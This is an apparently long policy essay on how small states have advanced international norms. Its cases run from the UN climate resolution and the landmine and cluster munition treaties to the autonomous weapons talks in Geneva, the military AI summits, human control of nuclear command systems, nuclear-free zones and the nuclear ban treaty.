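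The United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* records the final vote of 141 to 8 on 20 May 2026. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against, and India was among the 28 that abstained. No government had objected in 2023 when the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for its opinion, but 36 did not endorse that opinion in 2026. The American delegate rejected the "so-called obligations". The UN Secretary-General is to report in 2027 on how to improve compliance, and the subject returns to the Assembly's agenda in 2028.

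Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) argues that the vote matters as a statement of what states think the law requires. Courts use such statements as part of the evidence for customary law, so the 141 votes may strengthen a later case. These statements have done little for climate diplomacy so far. At the UN climate talks in Belém in late 2025, Saudi Arabia refused to have the court's opinion in the final texts and called it a "red, red line".

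Two other island states, Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu, sought an advisory opinion without going through the Assembly. In 2021 the two states, with about 100,000 people between them, signed a treaty creating a commission of small island states that could request an opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In May 2024, over a year before the ICJ gave its opinion, the tribunal found that greenhouse gases absorbed by the ocean count as marine pollution. This route required no majority vote, but the tribunal could rule only on the law of the sea.

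### How norms spread

A resolution or opinion that nobody can enforce may still matter if it changes what governments regard as acceptable. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how this can happen.

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, norm entrepreneurs, people who believe strongly in a standard of conduct, try to persuade governments to adopt it. They usually work through a campaign group or an international organisation, and much of their effort goes into changing how others see the problem. If enough governments accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point and the second stage, a cascade, begins. Other governments now join quickly, often with little pressure from their own citizens, because they want the approval of their peers or do not want to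 be among the last holdouts. In the third stage people stop arguing about the norm, just as few governments today would discuss whether women should be allowed to vote.

Finnemore and Sikkink thought the tipping point rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted a norm, which would now mean about 65. Which states adopt it also matters, because some are "critical", meaning the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. In the campaign against landmines, for instance, the decisions of Britain and France counted for more because both had produced the weapons.

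About 65 small states could bring a norm on nuclear weapons to the one-third mark without any nuclear-armed state, or one on frontier AI without the United States or China. The theory gives little reason to expect a cascade among the critical states in that case, although the small states would have made it easier for a critical state to change its mind. Finnemore and Sikkink admitted that nobody could yet explain why norms reach a tipping point or predict when they will. Their main examples, women's suffrage and landmines, are also norms that did spread. To estimate how often a norm spreads after a third of the world's states adopt it, one would also have to count the norms that got that far and then stalled.

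Christine Ingebritsen's article *Norm Entrepreneurs* (2002) applies the idea to five small states, the Nordic countries. They are militarily weak and lie at the edge of Europe, but she argues that they have changed international standards on the environment, conflict resolution and foreign aid. For example, Sweden hosted the first large UN conference on the environment in 1972, and Norway brokered talks between Israel and the Palestinians. She attributes much of their influence to practising at home what they recommend abroad and to a reputation for having few selfish motives.

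Foreign aid shows the limits of this influence. In 1970 the General Assembly set a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid. Norway, Sweden and Denmark have met it for most of the time since. In 2024 Luxembourg was the only other member of the OECD's donor committee that did. The norm has spread in the sense that most rich governments accept the target in principle, but few give that much. Governments will presumably be even less willing to give up nuclear weapons or slow down their AI companies than to spend less than 1% of national income on aid.

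*International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, a blog post by a doctoral student in international relations, likewise advises people who work on these risks to look for policies that reduce states' military and economic power as little as possible. But it points out that governments' ideas of their own interests can change. Great powers once thought colonies essential and now do without them, and a taboo against chemical weapons helped bring about a treaty that bans them.

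### Too few diplomats

Small states have an equal vote in the General Assembly but less say in drafting its resolutions. The Assembly passes about 300 resolutions a year, and its six main committees meet in parallel each autumn, so a mission with four diplomats cannot attend every meeting.

For *Unequal Actors in Equalising Institutions* (2013), the political scientist Diana Panke surveyed and interviewed diplomats at UN missions in New York, then tested statistically which features of a country went with a more active delegation. Countries with more staff and money, both in New York and in their ministries at home, took part in more negotiations. Small countries are at a disadvantage before talks begin, because a diplomat needs instructions from the capital and a small ministry may have nobody who has read the draft. Without a national position, a delegation has little to say even if it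 attends.

Panke measures how active a delegation is, not how much it gets its way. A country that speaks rarely may still do well on the few subjects it cares about. Some small states are also far more active than expected for their size. According to Panke, small states can partly make up for having few staff by setting priorities and sharing work within regional groups.

Tuvalu's delegate needed only a short statement in the climate debate of May 2026 because, according to a United Nations transcript, Tuvalu associated itself with speeches by Palau for the Alliance of Small Island States, Solomon Islands for the Pacific Islands Forum and Fiji for another Pacific group. Members of the Alliance of Small Island States, which dates from 1990, agree on core positions before climate talks and then press them through different channels. This lets a country with one or two negotiators follow a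 meeting that runs in many rooms at once. Regional groups have to find a position that every member can accept, though, and many cannot find one on nuclear weapons. The European Union, for example, includes both France, which has nuclear weapons, and Austria, which wants them all abolished.

The Forum of Small States is mainly a place to exchange information and meet potential partners. Singapore founded it in 1992 with 16 members, and its 108 members today have too little in common to negotiate as a bloc, but smaller coalitions can form from within it. For instance, Singapore led more than sixty small states in the negotiations on the UN's 2024 Pact for the Future. Singapore also started a digital version of the forum in 2022, and with Rwanda it has led work on a guide to AI governance for the members. A government with no AI specialists gets some advice this way, but it would still need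 its own people to negotiate a treaty.

Most small states specialise. Costa Rica became an expert on small arms. It took a leading part in negotiating the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, and its ambassador presided over a UN review conference on small arms in 2024. Estonia specialised in cybersecurity, and in 2021, during its term on the Security Council, it held the council's first formal meeting on the subject. A small foreign ministry might be able to keep a team of two or three people working on engineered pandemics or AI for a decade if it accepts having little to say about most other issues.

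### Where the agenda is still open

Specialists can probably achieve more on a subject that few others have taken up. In *Existential risks to humanity should concern international policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) searched the UN's digital library and found 97 mentions of existential risk, 67 of which concerned nuclear war. The other 30 covered every other danger and existential risk in general. They conclude that the UN pays too little attention to risks such as AI, synthetic biology and supervolcanoes, and they want member states to press it to do the kind of work on them that it already does on nuclear war and asteroids.

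The count is a rough guide. UN bodies produce a great deal about pandemics without calling them existential, and a search of this kind could miss most of it. The count also predates much of the Assembly's work on AI, including its first resolution on the subject in 2024. And governments may have avoided a subject because they do not want the UN to deal with it, in which case a state that takes it up will meet resistance as soon as it proposes anything with consequences.

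Vanuatu's campaign would also be harder to copy for AI or engineered pathogens. Vanuatu could ask the court to interpret thirty years of climate treaties, and dozens of governments had already seen climate damage at home. There is much less law on dangerous AI systems, and no such system has destroyed a country. A coalition might build on the duty in customary law to prevent significant harm across borders, which the court applied to greenhouse gases. It is uncertain whether judges would extend that duty to a laboratory leak or an AI developer, and an unfavourable opinion could leave the coalition worse off than not asking.

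## Taking weapons talks out of a deadlocked forum

Governments negotiate many arms treaties by consensus, so the 141 votes Vanuatu won in the General Assembly would not have been enough. Small states and middle powers have twice responded by leaving such a forum and writing their own treaty, first on landmines and then on cluster munitions. Neither weapon threatens humanity's survival, but the same forum has spent more than a decade discussing weapons that choose their own targets, and some of the same states may soon have to decide whether to leave it again.

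### How the method works

One government has to invite the others to negotiate outside the usual forum. Any state can attend, but it can only observe unless it first endorses a short declaration accepting the aim, such as a ban by a certain date. The core group then takes a draft through several meetings in different capitals, which gives undecided governments time to join and campaigners time to press them.

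The final conference can adopt the treaty by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus. With ninety states voting, a government that dislikes a provision has to find thirty others to block it, whereas under a consensus rule it could do so alone. Delegations know this, so they tend to accept the best terms they can get, and the chair may never have to call a vote. A single country also cannot hold up entry into force, which needs only a set number of ratifications.

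The states with most of the weapons can still stay away. The core group has to decide how far to weaken the text to attract them, knowing they may refuse to sign anyway.

### The landmine and cluster munition treaties

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close, and it can stay live for decades after a war. In the mid-1990s the Red Cross estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month. Countries negotiated rules on mines under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has separate protocols on particular weapons. Its members met in 1995 and 1996 to strengthen the protocol on mines. Because decisions required consensus, they could agree only that antipersonnel mines must be detectable and that armies must fence and mark most of those that do not self-destruct.

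Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa in October 1996, and fifty took part. On the last day its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to come back and sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines before the end of 1997. He had not cleared this with Canada's allies. The core group of states behind the ban included Austria, Norway, Belgium, Ireland, Switzerland, Mexico and South Africa. It worked closely with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition that six charities had started in 1992. Austria wrote the first draft of the treaty. By the end of a June 1997 meeting in Brussels, 97 states had endorsed the aim, and about 90 negotiated the final text in Oslo that September.

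The United States joined the talks late and asked for an exception for Korea, another for the antipersonnel mines packed around its anti-tank mines, a delay of up to nine years, and a right to withdraw if attacked. In a consensus forum, the other states would have had to accept some of these changes or end the talks without a treaty. In Oslo they refused, and the United States did not sign.

They made other concessions instead. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, lets parties keep some antipersonnel mines for training, and has no inspectorate. Parties can ask a suspected violator to explain itself and can vote to send a fact-finding mission, but they have never sent one.

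Norway used the same method ten years later for cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area. Many fail to explode and then act like mines. Israel had dropped up to four million of these small bombs on southern Lebanon in 2006, mostly in the last three days of the war. When states at a CCW conference that November would not agree to negotiate a ban, Norway announced it would hold its own talks. Its partners in the core group were Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See, and 46 states endorsed the aim at the first meeting in Oslo in February 2007. Meetings followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

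This time the core group made larger concessions to allies of the United States. Several allies feared that their soldiers could be prosecuted for fighting alongside Americans, so the treaty lets parties join military operations with states that use cluster munitions. France and Germany wanted to keep certain artillery shells that release two submunitions, each with sensors to find a single armoured vehicle, so the negotiators defined cluster munitions in a way that excludes them. These shells presumably leave fewer duds in the ground, but they also use their sensors to pick the target, the feature that now worries the same governments.

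| | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| First meeting | Ottawa, October 1996 | Oslo, February 2007 |
| Text adopted | Oslo, September 1997 | Dublin, May 2008 |
| States signing when it opened | 122 | 94 |
| Ratifications needed | 40 | 30 |
| Entry into force | March 1999 | August 2010 |
| Deadline for destroying stockpiles | 4 years | 8 years |
| Reservations | Not allowed | Not allowed |

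### What the treaties changed

By late 2025, 166 states had joined the landmine treaty, though five European members have since left it over the threat from Russia. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Some gave up a good deal, including Italy, which had been one of the world's main exporters and destroyed about seven million.

The number of victims fell, but not steadily. Landmine Monitor, a yearly report by the campaign that pressed for the ban, recorded about 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999 and under 3,500 in 2013. The figure was back to roughly 9,000 in 2016, during wars in Syria, Yemen, Afghanistan and elsewhere, and was about 6,300 in 2024. These counts include people killed or hurt by other explosives left over from war and by armed groups' home-made mines. Recording has also improved in some countries and collapsed in others. The treaty probably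 caused much of the fall before 2013, because it made governments clear mined land and helped raise the money to do so. It had less influence over the wars that came later.

The cluster munition treaty has about 110 parties. By the end of 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions, and researchers have found no case of a party using one since 2008. But the same researchers counted over 1,100 cluster munition casualties in 2022, the most since they began reporting, and the great majority were in Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapon, and neither is a party to the treaty.

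Supporters of both treaties argue that they also restrain states that never joined, and for about twenty years some evidence supported this. The United States has not used antipersonnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, apart from one reported incident in Afghanistan in 2002. It removed its stocks from Norway, Italy and Spain because those countries had joined the mine ban treaty. Legal trade in the mines almost stopped. In most years of the 2010s, Landmine Monitor found fewer than five governments laying new ones. Investors also had some effect. Norway's state investment fund sold its shares in Singapore Technologies Engineering in 2002 because the company made antipersonnel mines. In 2015 the company announced that it no longer made antipersonnel mines or cluster munitions, although Singapore has joined neither treaty.

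The treaties are only partly responsible for this. The United States suspended exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992, four years before the Ottawa meeting. Wars between regular armies, which are the main reason to lay large minefields, were also rare in this period. States that expected to need mines mostly stayed out, so the parties' good record partly reflects who chose to join.

Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024, even though Ukraine is a party to the landmine treaty. A treaty that a weapon's main users haven't joined seems to change what non-members buy, sell and store when they have little need of the weapon, but it has done much less to stop them from using it in a major war.

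Governments still support both treaties in principle. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports that a resolution inviting all states to join the landmine treaty passed in December 2025 by 159 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions and only Russia against. The equivalent resolution on cluster munitions passed by 138 to 2, with 35 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. Dozens of the governments that voted in favour have not joined the treaty concerned.

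### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack a target without a person approving the strike. It compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target, which it can do without AI. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who launches it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone that a pilot steers and fires by radio is not autonomous in this sense. Armies want autonomy partly because an enemy can jam the radio link that such a drone needs.

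The laws of war already apply to these weapons. Soldiers must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, whatever weapons they use. The dispute is over whether to add specific rules. According to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, the Red Cross wants to ban weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, as well as those designed or used to attack people directly. It would restrict the rest.

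Members of the CCW began discussing the subject in 2014 and set up a group of government experts that first met in 2017. The group works by consensus too. By 2022 it had produced little more than a list of principles, so the states that wanted a treaty began building support elsewhere. Seventy of them made a joint statement at the General Assembly that October. Costa Rica invited the governments of Latin America and the Caribbean to a conference in February 2023, and over thirty of them called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty. Similar regional meetings followed in Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. Austria hosted a conference in Vienna in April 2024 that more than 140 states attended.

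Austria also took the subject to the General Assembly, where states outside the CCW can vote too. Computer Weekly reports that the Assembly's disarmament committee passed the first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The resolution also put the subject on the next year's agenda, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 campaign groups. The committee has voted on the subject every year since. The result was 161 to 3 in 2024, 156 to 5 in 2025, and 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, on 29 October 2026.

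These totals have hardly changed, but each resolution has asked for more. The first mainly asked the UN Secretary-General for a report. The second set up talks in New York, which Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* describes as the first to include all states. The third asked the Geneva group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations", and the fourth urged governments to negotiate rules. About 160 governments have accepted a stronger text each time, which is some sign of commitment.

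Many of the sponsors are small states. The UN's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the draft of the third resolution, opens by listing 21 sponsors. At least twelve of these have fewer than 10 million people, including Austria, Costa Rica, Ireland, Kiribati, Liechtenstein, Malta, San Marino and Tonga.

The opposition is also small, but it includes states that matter more for this purpose. The full Assembly adopted the third resolution in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi voting against. The United States had voted for the first two. China, Iran, Türkiye, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Argentina and Nicaragua abstained, and several of these seven make or use large numbers of military drones. China says it favours a binding treaty "when conditions have matured", which a French analyst quoted by Excélsior regards as calculated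 ambiguity.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference about every five years, and supporters of a treaty had been working towards the one in November 2026. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross had called for a binding treaty by 2026. In early September, the Geneva experts finally agreed on a text. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the text defined the weapons and that 128 countries accepted it. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* quotes the foreign minister of the Netherlands, which chaired the group, calling the text an important step. The experts left open whether the final instrument would be legally binding.

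Governments then proposed competing plans. Brazil, speaking for 47 states, and Algeria, speaking for the African countries, called for binding rules. Fifty countries, including France, said it was urgent to establish human control over the use of force. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting. Four of these seven had been in the core group on cluster munitions.

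The seven did not get their mandate. Russia had been fighting over procedure since before the conference, in part to stop the European Union from using it to denounce the war in Ukraine. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report, says that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The delegates argued over a few words until the early hours of Saturday 21 November, and because of the lost time they never reviewed how members were carrying out the existing protocols.

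The members ended by asking the experts "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts are also to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. Both can be right. The members had never before agreed to draft an instrument of any kind, but Russia or the United States can still block this one in 2028.

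Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The CCW has 128 parties, so a two-thirds majority would have required at most 86 votes. If most of the 100 supporters belong to the CCW, the proposal would probably have passed under the voting rules used in Oslo and Dublin.

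### Whether to leave Geneva

Supporters of leaving can point to the CCW's record. It could not ban landmines in 1996 or cluster munitions in 2006, and in both cases the states that left had a treaty within two years. Bot Mutiny repeats a claim that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. This overlooks a 2003 protocol, though that protocol mainly deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war. Drones are also improving quickly. Brazil's ambassador said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Once many armies depend on autonomous weapons, fewer governments will want to give them up.

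The coalition may already be large enough to start talks outside the forum. Brazil spoke for 47 states in September 2026, about as many as started either of the earlier processes. Ukraine depends on drones more than almost any other country, but LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists it among the states that supported a binding protocol or would have accepted one.

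Russia said in 2023 that a separate track at the UN would undermine the CCW, according to a UN summary of the committee's debate. Russia itself does the most to obstruct the CCW, but a better version of its argument is that a modest rule countries follow could prevent more harm than a strict one they ignore. The weak rules on mines that the CCW adopted in 1996 bind the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel, none of which has joined the mine ban.

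Governments faced a choice of this kind over cluster munitions. After the Dublin treaty, the United States and others tried to negotiate a weaker protocol in the CCW. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980, which the American delegation said would cover more than two million of its own. In November 2011 about fifty states, led by Norway, Austria, Mexico and Costa Rica among others, blocked it. They argued that it would give newer cluster munitions legal approval and undo the stigma the Dublin treaty had created. They may have been right, but as a result no treaty specifically restricts cluster munitions for the countries with the largest stocks. States that move talks on autonomous weapons out of Geneva will probably face the same choice.

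A treaty that nearly all drone-making countries refused to join would also do little in its first years. France is among the fifty countries that want human control, but it has not said it would follow Brazil out of the CCW. Governments near Russia's border are leaving the landmine treaty and seem unlikely to accept new limits on weapons they may need.

Supporters could also ask the General Assembly to run the negotiations, which would let the great powers take part without being able to block the result. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus, and about a week later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly also set up the talks that led to the nuclear ban treaty in 2017. A treaty negotiated this way has more standing than one from a private conference, though opponents who take part can use the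 talks to weaken it.

InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials already want states to prepare for a process outside the CCW. That seems sensible whatever happens in the next two years. The seven could take part in the Geneva drafting, which at least shows what Russia and the United States will accept. Meanwhile, they could choose a host, recruit partners in Africa and Asia, and write their own text. If the talks fail in 2028, the seven could start negotiating at once. The United States and Russia may also offer more in Geneva if they believe the others are ready to leave.

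### The military AI summits

A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover the other ways armies use AI, such as analysing intelligence, suggesting targets and planning operations. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to discuss military AI as a whole. They chose declarations over a treaty so that the great powers might take part.

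At first this worked. About sixty governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number, but not China, backed a more detailed document in Seoul in September 2024, which said that humans should keep control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. Neither the United States nor China did, even though signing created no legal obligations.

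The two founders have also taken the subject to the General Assembly. In December 2025 it voted 167 to 5 for informal talks in Geneva on military AI. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China evidently did not oppose the talks. They give states that missed the summits a chance to take part.

### AI in nuclear command

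AI in nuclear command has the most direct link to existential risk. Command systems detect an attack, advise leaders and carry their orders to the forces. AI could help sort sensor data faster, but it could also mistake something harmless for a missile launch and leave leaders little time to question the warning. In 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false. An automated system, or an officer who had learned to trust one, might have passed it on.

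In 2025, Mexico led a resolution on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The UN's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* names the other original sponsors as Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Four of the six sponsors, including Mexico in the count, have fewer than 10 million people. Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Indonesia and Ireland were among those that added their names later. The resolution demands that humans keep control and oversight of these systems, including any that use AI, until nuclear weapons are abolished.

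The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The opponents were six of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea) and Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained. It said it had weighed the opportunities of AI against the risks, according to Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

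This was a much weaker result than the vote on autonomous weapons, although the idea behind it is less controversial. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had endorsed the Seoul document, and Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the resolution also covers warning and communications systems, where nuclear-armed states may want to use AI, and it comes from countries that want to abolish nuclear weapons. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, an Indian analysis, likewise describes a divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as one of the resolution's main limits.

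A narrower text about only the decision to launch might have won over some opponents and abstainers, but the sponsors would have had to drop the part about warning systems, where AI is arguably most likely to cause a mistake. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that the parties to the nuclear ban treaty repeated the call for human control in December 2026, but all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted their meeting.

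### Why software is harder to ban than a mine

Landmines were an unusually good subject for this kind of treaty. They were an old weapon that cost a few dollars each, and most armies could give them up without losing a war. When the Ottawa process began, many officers already thought they could do without them. Autonomous weapons are also becoming cheap, but their military value is rising. A government that renounces them today does not know what it is giving up, and it has to trust that its enemies will renounce them too.

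A mine is also a physical object, so an official can count a stockpile and blow it up in front of journalists. The difference between a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may be a software update, which an army can install overnight and remove before an inspection. Examining the drone or the damage does not show whether a person approved the strike. In 2021 a UN panel suggested that a Turkish-made drone might have attacked fighters in Libya on its own the year before, and analysts still disagree about whether it did. A treaty might require armies to record who authorised each attack, but someone would need a way to check that the records were genuine.

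The mine campaign also had thousands of survivors, many of whom had lost a leg and could tell diplomats what had happened to them, whereas the victims of an autonomous weapon may never know that one attacked them. Governments have sometimes acted before there were victims. In 1995, members of the CCW agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. But no army depended on those lasers, and the ban did not cover other military lasers.

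Frontier AI fits the model even less well. Many of the states that banned landmines had made or stored them, or had minefields on their land, so the treaty reduced the danger even though the United States, Russia and China did not join. The governments likely to join an early treaty on frontier AI could restrict what companies sell in their markets and what their armies buy, but almost none of them has a frontier developer to regulate.

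## Nuclear-free zones, the nuclear ban treaty and court cases

Small states have done more to stop nuclear weapons from spreading than to eliminate existing ones. Their greatest success, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, began with an Irish proposal in 1958 and depended on both superpowers coming to want much the same thing. Small states later used court cases and the nuclear ban treaty to press nuclear powers for disarmament, which those powers did not want.

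### Ireland and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons. Ireland had fewer than three million people and had belonged to the UN for less than three years. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, argued that every new nuclear-armed state would make an accidental or local nuclear war more likely. He proposed that the General Assembly set up a committee to study the danger. The main paragraph won 37 votes to none, but 44 states abstained, including the United States. Aiken withdrew the proposal.

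He proposed a different version each autumn. In 1959 the Assembly passed one by 68 votes to 0, but the Soviet bloc abstained because the text would have let the United States keep weapons on its allies' territory. In 1960 the Assembly passed another, again by 68 votes to 0. The Soviet Union supported that one, but the United States abstained because it did not want to make even a temporary promise that nobody could verify. The Assembly passed the third resolution unanimously on 4 December 1961.

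It called for a treaty with two promises. States with nuclear weapons would not give other countries control of them or the information needed to make them. States without them would not make or acquire any. These promises became the first two articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The word "control" helped win over the Americans, since they could keep weapons in West Germany as long as their own troops had custody of them.

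Both superpowers had good reasons to accept the proposal. The Soviet Union feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. The United States did not want its allies to build arsenals that it could not control and that might pull it into a war. Each would have distrusted a text written by the other, so it helped that the proposal came from a neutral country with no nuclear weapons and no prospect of getting any. The two governments still took until August 1967 to present identical drafts. The United States first had to give up a plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews, and China's first nuclear test in 1964 probably made both sides more willing to compromise.

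Countries without nuclear weapons wanted something in return for agreeing not to acquire them. Mexico, Sweden and six other non-aligned states sat on the Geneva committee that discussed drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they pressed for a commitment to disarm. They got Article VI, which obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament but sets no deadline. Ireland was the first country to ratify the treaty, in 1968.

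President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The treaty is only partly responsible, because American security guarantees, American threats and the cost of a weapons programme also deterred governments. The superpowers might have agreed on something similar without Ireland, though perhaps later and in different words. But if Aiken's resolutions helped even a little to keep the number at nine, they could be the most valuable thing a small state has done about existential risk.

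### Nuclear-free zones

In a nuclear-free zone, the countries of a region agree by treaty not to make, acquire, test or host nuclear weapons. They can do this without outside permission, but they also want promises from nuclear powers, so each treaty has protocols, which are separate agreements for outside powers to join. The most important one commits the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members.

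Latin America was the first populated region to create a nuclear-free zone. The Cuban missile crisis nearly started a nuclear war in October 1962, and within six months the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico had called for a regional ban on nuclear weapons. Alfonso García Robles, a Mexican diplomat, led the negotiations for the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in 1967.

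The negotiators agreed on terms that suited both cautious countries and those ready to commit. The treaty would fully enter into force only when every country in the region had joined and the outside powers had ratified the protocols, but any country could waive these conditions for itself. By 1969 enough had done so for the treaty to take effect among them. Argentina and Brazil, the two countries most able to build a bomb, did not become full members until 1994. The treaty had not prevented either from running a secret nuclear programme under military rule. But when their civilian governments decided to end the rivalry, they could join a treaty that nearly all their neighbours already belonged to. In 2002 Cuba became the last country in the region to join.

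All five recognised nuclear powers had ratified the non-use protocol by 1979. They gave up little, because none of them planned to base weapons in Latin America. The United States also declared that members could still let nuclear-armed ships and aircraft pass through, and that it might reconsider its promise if a member attacked with a nuclear power's help.

The South Pacific followed with the Treaty of Rarotonga in 1985, while France was still testing nuclear weapons in Polynesia. The treaty bans nuclear weapons on members' territory and the dumping of radioactive waste at sea. Australia wanted a text that would not disturb its alliance with the United States, so the treaty lets each member decide whether to admit foreign ships. This let New Zealand ban nuclear-armed ships while Australia kept admitting American ships. Vanuatu stayed out for ten years because it thought the treaty was too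 weak.

Rarotonga has three protocols. The first asks France, the United Kingdom and the United States to apply the treaty's main bans to their Pacific territories. The second commits signatories not to attack members with nuclear weapons, and the third commits them not to test in the zone. The Soviet Union and China signed the second and third within two years. France, the United Kingdom and the United States signed all three only in March 1996, two months after France's last test. The United States has not ratified them, because the Senate has never voted on them.

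| Zone | Treaty opened | In force | Nuclear powers that have ratified the non-use protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1967 | 1969 | All five |
| South Pacific | 1985 | 1986 | China, France, Russia, UK |
| Southeast Asia | 1995 | 1997 | None by 2025 |
| Africa | 1996 | 2009 | China, France, Russia, UK |
| Central Asia | 2006 | 2009 | China, France, Russia, UK |

The Southeast Asian treaty covers its members' continental shelves and the seas up to 200 nautical miles from their coasts, including waters that American and Chinese submarines use. The nuclear powers have been much slower to accept a zone that might restrict their forces.

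More than 110 countries belong to a nuclear-weapon-free zone. The zones make another Cuban missile crisis less likely there, and any member that wanted a bomb would have to break or leave one more treaty. But Europe, South Asia and Northeast Asia, where a nuclear war is most likely to start, have no zone. The UN General Assembly has called for one in the Middle East since 1974, without success.

### How the nuclear ban treaty came about

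By 2010 many governments had lost patience with the slow progress on disarmament under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Norway, Mexico and Austria took up the approach that had worked for landmines, and held three conferences on how nuclear weapons harm people rather than on their role in security. Norway's conference, in Oslo in March 2013, drew 127 states. Mexico's drew 146 in February 2014, and Austria's drew 158 that December. Relief organisations explained that they could not cope with the aftermath of even one nuclear explosion over a city. The five recognised nuclear powers boycotted the first two conferences, but the United States and the United Kingdom attended the third.

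Austria ended its conference with a pledge to work to "fill the legal gap". Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons outright, but not nuclear ones. Another 126 governments eventually joined the pledge. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations on a ban.

The talks took place in New York in 2017 under a Costa Rican chair, Elayne Whyte Gómez. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, and so did every NATO member except the Netherlands, whose parliament had wanted it to take part. On 7 July the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. The Netherlands voted against because the text conflicted with its duties in NATO, and Singapore abstained. In October 2020 Honduras supplied the last of the 50 ratifications the treaty needed to enter into force, which it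 did on 22 January 2021.

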